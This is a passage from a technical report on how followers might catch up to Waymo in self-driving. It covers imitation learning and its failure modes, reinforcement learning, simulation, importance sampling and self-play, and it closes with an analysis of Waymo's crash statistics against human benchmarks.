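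The extra penalty is then at most roughly u × e × T points, where u is the penalty one wrong action adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u equal to 1, the bound falls from 36 points to 0.06. If the expert needs two seconds to recover, u could be 20, which raises the bound to 1.2. If even an expert can't recover from a mistake, such as driving into a river, u can be as large as T, and correction isn't guaranteed to help. The comparison also assumes that the model reaches the same low error rate in the awkward situations it creates, which is harder than reaching it on the expert's drives.

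The 36 points are a worst case. Because e is an average over the whole drive, every error could come in the first step, in which case 6% of drives would go wrong at once and stay wrong for all 600 steps. If the errors were spread evenly over the minute, the maximum would be about 18. The theorem also allows for a car that never recovers, whereas a real car that has drifted 20 centimetres is still in its lane and its cameras can see the markings, so it may be able to recover.

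In another respect, the bound may be too optimistic for driving. It counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice from a list, but a model's steering angle will never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in continuous control a simple imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. For text, a suitable training method can sometimes remove the effect of length. This difference is a technical reason to doubt Khosrowshahi's analogy between driverless cars and language models.

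Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the problem. In their simulations, models did better if they generated actions by diffusion, as Alpamayo does, and better still if they committed to several actions at a time. The researchers proved that plain imitation works if the expert's recorded drives are varied enough.

### What researchers added to imitation

Bansal and colleagues tested a model in simulation that was trained only to imitate recorded driving. In 20 cases, they placed it on a curved road, off the lane centre and at a slight angle, and it never recovered. When they parked a car at the roadside, the model hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

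Bansal and colleagues made two main additions to the training. First, they shifted the car in recorded examples by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had gone, which gave the model examples of recovery. Second, they penalised any proposed path that overlapped another object or left the road. In half of the examples they switched off the imitation target, so only the penalties counted. The final model recovered in all 20 cases and hit the parked car in 10% of its tests. It also drove a real car, though they said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. Neither addition requires more driving, so a follower can use both.

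They also hid the car's own recent motion, one of the model's inputs, in half of the examples to keep the model from using it as a shortcut. A driver about to stop at a stop sign is usually slowing down already, so a model can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When that model is in control, nothing makes the car start slowing, so it drives past the sign.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied such shortcuts more generally. They give the example of a video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road. Extra information can therefore make driving worse. They cite an experiment in a video-game city in which a model that received the car's past path predicted human driving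 better than one that didn't. When the two models drove, the first covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. The learner has to find out what happens when one occurs without the other, either by asking an expert or by testing its own guesses. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, still calls this kind of problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert.

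Waymo's researchers then added trial and error to imitation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The researchers then trained the driving model in simulation by reinforcement learning, penalising it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. A second network learned to estimate the total penalty each action would eventually lead to. The training included one imitation update for every eight reinforcement-learning updates, which kept the driving humanlike without a separate rule for every driving courtesy.

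The table shows results for models trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means the car had a collision or left the road, and progress is the distance it covered compared with the human driver.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
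| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined model failed 38% less often than the best imitation method. That is a useful gain, but it would take about five such reductions to cut failures tenfold, which is one nine of reliability. Across all scenes, the best imitation method did slightly better, though the difference could be due to variation between training runs. The combined model also made less progress, so it may have been safer partly because it drove more cautiously.

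The failure rates in the simulation are not road failure rates. Failing in 2.81% of ten-second scenes would mean a failure about every six minutes of driving. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded paths and could not brake for the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. In 15 of the combined model's failures, another vehicle hit the car after it left its recorded path, compared with 6 for the imitation method. The test may therefore understate the benefit of reinforcement learning.

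### How current systems combine the two

By 2026, imitation had become mainly the first stage of training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of recent systems that begin with imitation and then refine the model in a second stage, called post-training. Engineers may do this with a stronger teacher model, comparisons between better and worse paths, or rewards. Alpamayo also follows this order. However, rewards can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and a model trained only by imitation rarely produces anything far from what the drivers did.

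Post-training can take few resources. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps a car in its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. They left its vision network unchanged and trained 5% of the parameters. As in DAgger, they let the model drive, in this case in simulation. Whenever it strayed, a teacher program with access to the map computed a path back.

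In 433 test scenes, the original model scored zero in 247, mostly because it left the road or route or hit something. Training on human recordings reduced that to 91 scenes, and training on the model's own mistakes reduced it to about 35. The final training run took one hour on one graphics processor, and the whole process took about 36 processor-hours. The model came third in Nvidia's 2026 simulated driving challenge. Conventional code contributed a good deal, since the model failed in 103 scenes without a rule that limited its speed behind other vehicles. A model that fails in about 35 of 433 short scenes is still far from reliable enough for driverless use.

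Companies can also collect corrections on the road. When a person takes over from a car, the recording shows a situation the car's own driving led to and how the person responded. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes training on such takeovers. In one simulated test, the original model braked at 2.5 m/s² for a pedestrian and hit them, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time. A company can get takeover data only by operating its own cars or having customers who operate them.

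Published work doesn't yet show how close these methods can come to driverless reliability. *OPTED* (September 2026) says that nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning of end-to-end models at the scale that superhuman driving requires. Yang and colleagues found few tests on real roads, and those used different vehicles, places and measures. Waymo and Tesla may well be ahead of the published research, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to tell.

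### Why a path close to the human one can be dangerous

Imitation learning trains a model to stay close to the path a human drove. Measuring that closeness is also the easiest way to score a driving model, because it requires only recordings, but the score can be badly misleading. In 2018, Waymo's pure imitation model stayed closer to human paths than the final ChauffeurNet model did, even though the final model drove far better.

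One reason is that the score is the model's average error across scenes. If a model matches the human exactly in 9,999 scenes and is five metres off in the one where a child runs into the road, its average error is half a millimetre. The score also treats a harmless half-metre error towards an empty verge the same as one towards an oncoming lorry, which may be dangerous.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, used a method they call FluidTest to judge whether a model's departures from a human driver's path added danger. Human reviewers compared the two paths in 151 difficult scenes selected from a public Waymo dataset. AI agents then sorted the dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, such as failing to yield, and humans settled the cases the agents could not.

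They tested three driving models: Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model; RAP, a more conventional end-to-end model; and VMA, their own internal model.

| Model | Average distance from the human path over five seconds | Scenes with an added threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

Poutine was closest to the human drivers but added the most threats, while RAP was furthest from them and added the fewest. VMA and RAP differ by only about three scenes, but the gap between Poutine and RAP is probably real. Within a single model, larger departures from the human driving tended to be more dangerous. Distance from the human drivers was a poor guide to danger mainly when comparing different models, which is the comparison needed to judge whether a follower has caught up.

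Human raters' scores were an even poorer guide. In the Waymo dataset, 40% of the highest-rated paths still added a threat. In one scene, the human driver yielded to a cyclist on the left and the model didn't, but raters gave the model's path a perfect 10.

Sun and colleagues chose hard scenes and told reviewers to count any plausible future risk, so the percentages do not mean that these models would crash in half of all difficult scenes. They built their own version of Poutine because its developers had released no code. The three researchers who did the labelling agreed in 79% of cases, but two less practised reviewers were less consistent.

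Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a different test. The model DrivoR scored 93.7 out of 100 on a benchmark that uses fixed recordings, ahead of their own model's 88.5. In closed-loop simulation, DrivoR scored 0.349 out of 1 and theirs 0.907. The comparison favours their model because it had trained in that simulator, but it still shows how poorly a score on fixed recordings predicts one in closed-loop simulation.

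### What a rival can learn by watching

A follower could send camera cars to trail Waymo's robotaxis and record their paths, speeds and some of their surroundings. The recordings would have some value for learning ordinary driving, such as how far to creep into a junction or how much room to leave a cyclist. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten observed miles are worth two or three demonstrated ones, which gives a rough idea of that value.

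If the camera cars trailed robotaxis for 100,000 miles, they would record about 100 of the 10,000 rare situations in the earlier illustration, or 1%, and nearly all of those only once.

Even when the follower filmed a rare event, it often couldn't tell why the robotaxi acted as it did. The car may have slowed because its lidar detected feet behind a bus, because its map showed a hidden driveway or because a remote agent had advised it. A model trained on the follower's recordings could only link the slowing to something the follower's own cameras captured, which is how causal confusion starts. de Haan and colleagues point out that someone learning from a human driver may not be able to put that driver into dangerous situations to see what happens. The follower has the same problem with a competitor's car on a public street.

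Skilled driving is also harder to imitate, because a robotaxi that hardly ever strays from its intended path provides few examples of returning to it. Plain imitation works best when the recorded drives are varied. A competitor can still learn from video that a situation occurs and that a car can get through it, which would help the competitor decide what to test.

### What access to the model would change

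If a follower could query the leader's model, most of these limits would disappear. In distillation, engineers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Yang and colleagues explain that the teacher's outputs are most useful for situations that the student's own actions have led to. Training on those outputs is DAgger with a model in place of the expert. Without endangering anyone, a follower could find out what the leader's car would do if a child stepped out from behind a van, at ten different speeds.

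But robotaxi companies sell rides, and a passenger can't choose the data that the car's driving model receives. The follower would need to send the model sensor data in the form it was trained on, which for Waymo means camera, lidar and radar data and a map, and then read out the path it planned. It would have to do this many times. Gao and colleagues used about 273,000 examples with a teacher's answer to adapt openpilot, and that was only for a simulated challenge.

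A follower would gain even more from having the model's weights, because it could then run the model as often as it liked and retrain it for its own car. Gao and colleagues could adapt openpilot in 36 processor-hours only because its weights are public, and their version kept the skill at following other vehicles that openpilot's developers had already built in. To do the same with Waymo's model, a follower would need Waymo's consent unless it stole the weights. Even with the weights, it would lack the onboard check, the remote staff and the other parts that make Waymo's service reliable.

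Nvidia does give that consent for Alpamayo. But Alpamayo has no driverless record, so a student model would learn from a teacher model whose failure rate on the road is unknown.

A follower can also train its own teacher model. *OPTED* describes a teacher that learned by reinforcement in a simple simulator, using map data instead of camera images. The teacher then corrected a camera-based model on the situations that model had reached. With this method a follower doesn't need the leader's model, but its car can learn to handle only the rare events that its simulator reproduces well enough.

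## Whether simulation and general AI models can replace miles on the road

If a simulator could realistically reproduce every rare situation that arises on the road, the leader's mileage would hardly matter, because a follower could rent computers instead of spending years driving. Published research suggests that a follower can get a lot of experience with rare situations without running a robotaxi fleet. It is harder to check whether that experience is accurate.

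### How engineers build a simulator

Engineers usually build a simulation from a log, the recording of a real drive. They extract the map and the position of every road user at each moment, then let the driving model control the car. In the simplest version, everyone else repeats their recorded movements. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original did, a van behind it may hit it. Engineers can instead control the van with a rule for keeping a safe gap or a model of how people drive. To test the cameras as well, they rebuild the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images and render what the cameras would see from a new position.

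A generative world model is a network trained on many hours of driving to predict what will happen next, given what the car does. It can create scenes that nobody recorded. The simulator feeds each prediction back into the network to produce the next one, so errors build up, much as they do when a car trained by imitation drifts off its path. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a survey of this research, describes long simulations in which objects vanish, the views from different cameras stop agreeing, and vehicles move in physically impossible ways.

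A simulator can be realistic in three respects: its sensor data can resemble what real cameras, radar and lidar would record, other road users can respond to the car as people would, and each kind of event can occur about as often as it does on real roads. Training a car doesn't require realistic frequencies, and a company may prefer to make dangerous events more common because the car then learns faster. But to calculate a failure rate, the company must know how often those events happen on real roads.

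### Testing for rare failures

Suppose a car fails once every million miles and its engineers want to measure that rate in simulation. If they drive ordinary simulated miles and count *k* failures, chance makes the count vary by about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. To get the error down to 30%, they need about 11 failures, which takes about 11 million simulated miles. They would have to repeat the test after every important software change.

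Importance sampling needs far fewer miles. Engineers make dangerous events more common and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular drive x in normal traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. After n altered drives, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over the drives that ended in a crash.

Suppose a car fails only when another driver cuts in sharply. This happens once every 100,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every ten cut-ins. The engineers change the simulator so that somebody cuts in every mile. The car now crashes about once every ten miles, but because cut-ins are 100,000 times more frequent than on real roads, each crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. After 100 simulated miles, the engineers can estimate the real rate at about one crash per million miles, with a 30% error. Plain sampling needed 11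 million miles to reach the same precision.

The correction works only if the engineers know the normal frequency. If sharp cut-ins really occur once every 20,000 miles, the car crashes five times as often as the engineers calculate. They also miss any danger the simulator leaves out. If mattresses in the road cause as many crashes as cut-ins do, the true rate is twice the estimate, and simulating more cut-ins won't reveal the error.

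Feng, Sun and colleagues made the best-known use of this method for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained a network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Only the most threatening vehicle does so, and only at selected moments. All other traffic behaves like the human drivers in recorded data.

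They changed so little because the weight P(x)/q(x) is a product with one factor for every move in the drive. If the simulator alters many moves, a few crashes can get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. Liu and Feng warn that importance sampling can become extremely inefficient in complex scenarios for this kind of reason. To train the network despite the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues discarded the uneventful moments, which in one experiment were 99.3% of the time steps. The network failed to learn how to cause crashes when trained on all the data, but succeeded once those moments were removed.

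The table shows how many test drives each method needed for the same precision.

| Test | Plain sampling | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
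| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles that its software treated as real traffic. Feng and colleagues wanted more precision than in the example above, with 90% confidence that the estimated failure rate was within 30% of the true rate. For a car that fails once per million miles, that would take about 30 million miles of plain sampling.

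The university team calls its results unbiased because, on average, the fast test gives the same answer as plain testing in the team's own model of traffic. That doesn't show that the model matches real traffic. The model includes road layouts and moving vehicles but not weather or temporary changes to the road, and adding those would take large amounts of new data. Still, the team built the test from recordings of ordinary drivers, without a driverless fleet. A company trying to catch up can do the same for dangers it already knows about.

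### Learning to drive without human examples

A follower can use self-play to gain experience as well as to test its car. A network practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Programs have mastered Go and chess this way. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applied the method to driving.

Their simulator has only eight maps, totalling 136 kilometres of road, which it stretches and flips for variety. Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same small network. Each road user tries to reach a destination and is penalised for collisions, running red lights and braking or turning too sharply. The simulator varies the size of these penalties, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network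 has no information about which kind of driver is approaching, so it has to learn to handle all of them.

One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres (a billion miles) in under ten days. That is nearly four times Waymo's driverless total as of June 2026. The run costs under $8,000, based on the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres. Even in simulation, uneventful driving teaches the network little, so the software skips up to 80% of the experience.

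The network then beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests, although it was trained without any human driving data. In the Waymo-based test, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that the network could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the network's car or the scene began with two objects overlapping. They were judging their own system, but if they are right, faults in the test made the raw count about 37 times the number of avoidable collisions.

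In its own simulator, the trained network drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison favours the network because all the other road users were copies of it, set to put safety first, and the simulator gave it their positions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work leaves out most of perception and that nobody can judge self-play on real roads until someone transfers it there. The simulator also represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so the network has never encountered a mattress or a flooded street.

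In self-play, copies of a driving model can also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that self-play exposes its system to dangerous situations that are rare in real driving. But it also says that a lawful, overcautious driver can be hit from behind after doing something other drivers don't expect.

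A little human driving seems to help a lot. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small imitation model on as little as 10 minutes of driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, penalising it for acting differently from the imitation model. The whole process took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They tested the second network in nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements.

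| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation with simulated practice | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but 30 hours brought no further gain. The network also left the road more often, which offsets part of the benefit. At-fault collisions occurred in 0.7% of nine-second scenes, or about one every 21 minutes of driving, though real traffic might make way for the car, which recorded traffic can't do.

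The method depends on more real driving data than the 30 minutes. Cornelisse and colleagues also took their simulator's maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's dataset, which Waymo's cars collected on real streets. A follower can use that data only because Waymo published it. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a company needs billions of miles of human driving to teach a car ordinary road manners.

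### Rare events from other people's cameras

A company trying to catch up can use dashcam video of rare events, such as a mattress on the road or unusual roadworks. Millions of drivers have recorded events that no single robotaxi fleet has encountered. But dashcams usually film only the road ahead, while a self-driving car has cameras on several sides, so a developer can't feed the video straight into its model.

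*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative video model to add side and rear views to front-camera video. The software first computes how the camera moved, then generates the new views, reusing what the front camera recorded earlier where possible and inventing the rest. The researchers made extra training data this way for the first Alpamayo model and tested the resulting model in Nvidia's AlpaSim simulator on 53 rare events, such as work zones and unusual vehicles.

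| Extra training data | Closed-loop score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

The generated views did almost as well as real ones, which helps a company without a large camera fleet. But most of the improvement over the original model came from randomly chosen drives, which account for 0.182 of the 0.214 gain in the score. The rare events with generated views added only 0.032. The collision rate of zero is also limited evidence of safety, because it comes from only 53 events. A car that crashed in 4% of such events would still have about an 11% chance of getting through all 53 without a crash.

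Adding more rare events didn't always help. When Liu and colleagues added generated views based on Waymo's public videos, the model improved with cyclists and unusual vehicles but got worse at complex junctions. The average score stayed at 0.748, and the collision rate rose to 5.6%. They concluded that the kind of data added matters more than the amount. A follower therefore has to know which rare events its car handles badly to choose the right videos.

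In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashcam videos of American work zones into simulated scenes. One moving camera can't reliably measure distance, so their software matches the video to street photographs with known locations to recover the camera's path, the shape of the road and the positions of cars and cones. They built 4,244 scenes from 17 cities and judged 2,201 of them consistent enough for closed-loop tests. A scene can still be three to nine metres out of line with the map, which matters when a closed lane is less than four metres wide.

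The closed-loop tests gave each planner the positions of everything around it, so it didn't have to recognise anything. Three learned planners, trained on a million ordinary driving scenes, still scored only 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7 out of 100. A planner with hand-written rules scored 53.0, and one that combined learning with a rule-based safety check scored 57.5. Removing the moving traffic made little difference, so the main difficulty was the altered road layout. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the best learned planner and the rule-based one both relied on the centre lines of mapped lanes, which helps in ordinary driving but not when cones mark a different path.

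Training on the dashcam scenes helped a different, camera-based model much more. Its average sideways distance from the human driver's path fell by 65%, from 31 to 11 centimetres. Training on Los Angeles alone reduced the overall path error in 15 of the other 16 cities, and adding more than ten cities brought little further improvement. So a follower may not need work-zone data from every city it wants to enter.

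But that improvement is in how closely the planned path matches a human's, which can be a poor guide to safety. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the weakest of the three learned planners on work zones from all 17 cities, its closed-loop score only came close to 24. Their videos also show only drivers who got through without incident, so a car can't learn from the videos what happens after a mistake. Driverless miles don't guarantee success in work zones either, since Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove into freeway construction zones.

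### What general AI models add

A general model might not need training on every rare event, because it has already learned something about flooded streets and fallen trees. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on 20,000 difficult clips from Motional's driving logs, in each of which something unusual had made the car change its behaviour.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 54.9% of multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and 38.3% of questions about how risky a different action would be. It was much worse at measuring, placing objects within the allowed error 2.4% of the time and predicting no paths for other road users with an average error within one metre. After training on Motional's clips, Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller open model, correctly answered 74.4% of the decision questions and 83.4% of the risk questions, but only 0.2% of its predicted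 paths met the same one-metre limit.

Current general models would probably score higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, as GPT-5.5's result in Nvidia's reasoning test suggests. But Gemini's main weakness was judging where other road users were and where they would be a few seconds later, and a better reasoning score doesn't show that a model can do that.

They also tested complete driving models, scoring each out of 100. The score falls sharply if the planned path causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise depends mostly on how closely the path matches the recorded driver's.

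| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | No training on Motional's clips | 50.5 |
| nuVLA, their own model | Ordinary driving from another dataset | 52.6 |
| nuVLA | Motional's difficult clips | 65.0 |
| nuVLA | The same clips with written explanations | 73.1 |

Alpamayo 1.5 builds on a general vision-language model, but it did worse than a model trained on examples of difficult driving. Some of the difference may come from Motional's cameras, or from a score that rewards driving like Motional's own vehicles. The test also used fixed recordings, so it couldn't show whether a model would recover from its own mistakes. Within those limits, general knowledge did not replace training on difficult driving.

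General models did make the examples easier to find and use. Gemini searched Motional's logs for difficult clips, and human experts accepted about 82% of its choices. It also drafted explanations of the driving decisions, using the positions of nearby objects and the path the car later took. Experts agreed with about 85% of these explanations, which improved nuVLA even when it produced no written reasoning while driving. In a separate experiment, writing out its reasoning first made the model about eight times slower, at 1.7 seconds per decision, and didn't improve its score.

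A follower with a modest fleet can use general models in the same way to get more from its own recordings. The models can find a rare event only if a car recorded it, but that car could be a supervised test vehicle or a customer's car.

### Checking the simulator against the road

A company that relies on simulation needs to know whether the simulated events are realistic and whether important ones are missing. Zeng and Dong found no standard way to measure how fully synthetic data covers the long tail of rare events, how plausible the data is, or how much it improves safety. Software that steers a simulator towards dangerous situations may produce crashes that couldn't happen in reality, or keep producing variations on the same few.

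A company can check a simulator directly by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure per million miles. To confirm that rate with a 30% error, the company needs to see about 11 real failures, which would take about 11 million miles of the driving that simulation was meant to replace. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than three weeks. Tesla's robotaxis would need about 20 weeks at their best weekly rate up to late October. A newcomer with 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need six years.

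A follower can shorten this by checking the parts separately. In the earlier example, it could use supervised cars or dashcams to count how often people cut in sharply, since that doesn't depend on who is driving the car behind. About 1.1 million miles would give the frequency with a 30% error. It could then use a test track to measure how often its own car crashes when somebody cuts in. Near misses can be a further check because they are more common than crashes, though a simulator that gets near misses right may still get crashes wrong.

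This works for dangers that the follower has thought to include. The San Francisco power cut is a harder case, because a simulator that tests one car at a time would show only a Waymo stopping safely at a dark traffic light, not the effect of many cars stopping at once. Followers can now simulate that event because Waymo had to describe it to a regulator. Waymo also has records of less public failures, which its rivals can't simulate until they run into the same problems or think of them on their own.

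## How many miles it takes to show that a rival is as safe

A rival that has trained mostly in simulation still has to put its cars on the road and count their crashes to show that they are safe. Serious crashes are so rare that a small fleet could drive for years without one, even if its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The number of miles a rival needs depends on which crashes it counts and on whether it wants to show that its cars are safer than human drivers or as safe as Waymo's.

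### What a record without crashes shows

If a car's crashes happen independently at an average of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. A company whose cars have driven n miles without a crash can therefore be 95% confident that their crash rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after three million miles without a crash, the upper limit is about one crash per million miles.

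In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. Waymo now drives about nine times as far in a year as that imaginary fleet would.

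The 275 million mile requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. The number is so large because the improvement is small. For cars with 80% fewer deaths, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at its spring 2026 pace.

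### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on a public web page that it updates every quarter. The June 2026 version covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's crash data come from reports to NHTSA, which requires every operator of driverless cars to report any known crash that causes damage or injury, however slight. For the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police reports and traffic counts from the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

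Both sides of the comparison count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it was, compared with human drivers.

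| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo claims that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, and that Waymo had 183, or 0.7 per million.

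The same calculation for serious crashes gives about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

The next table shows injury crashes by type. Waymo counts a crash whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
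|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
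| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Almost half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. These include crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, and a better driving model can prevent only some of those.

The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate. It ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the 841 crashes Waymo says it avoided. In Los Angeles, where the human benchmark is 2.49, Waymo's rate is 65% lower.

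Waymo's researchers published a comparison by crash type in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the record covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo says the web page applies the same methods to a record now almost five times as long. Peer reviewers have therefore assessed the method but not the newest figures.

### Objections to the comparison

The most common complaint is that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Quartz, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, says that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report crashes and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. In a statement published by Waymo (2026), Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions.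 Outsiders still rely on Waymo for the mileage, but that figure would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to eliminate the difference in injury crashes.

The adjustment for unreported human crashes is less certain, since it applies a national estimate to five areas. Without it, the human drivers' injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures, which have no such adjustment, also show an 82% reduction.

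Empty cars must lower Waymo's injury count somewhat, as other critics point out, since almost half of the company's miles in California had no passenger in the third quarter. But the count includes people outside the car, and a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, so the airbag results resolve most of this objection.

Time of day matters too, and the benchmark probably makes Waymo look less safe than it is on this count. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. According to *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), Waymo's summary of the research, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average. The share of driving done overnight is four times as high for Waymo as for people. After matching for place, day and hour, the researchers found 359 fewer injury crashes over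 127 million miles, and 53% of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with it can show whether they make streets safer than the present mix of drivers does, but sober, attentive drivers might crash much less often than average. Waymo says it can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

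CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disputes a *New York Times* opinion piece by Jonathan Slotkin, who compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment works. Slotkin's conclusion is sound for injuries. Human drivers would have had over a thousand injury crashes, and chance can't explain Waymo having 841 fewer. But Waymo's trips aren't assigned at random, as patients in a clinical trial are, so the conclusion still depends on how well the benchmark matches Waymo's driving. CleanTechnica's caution is fair for deaths, and Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a direct comparison.

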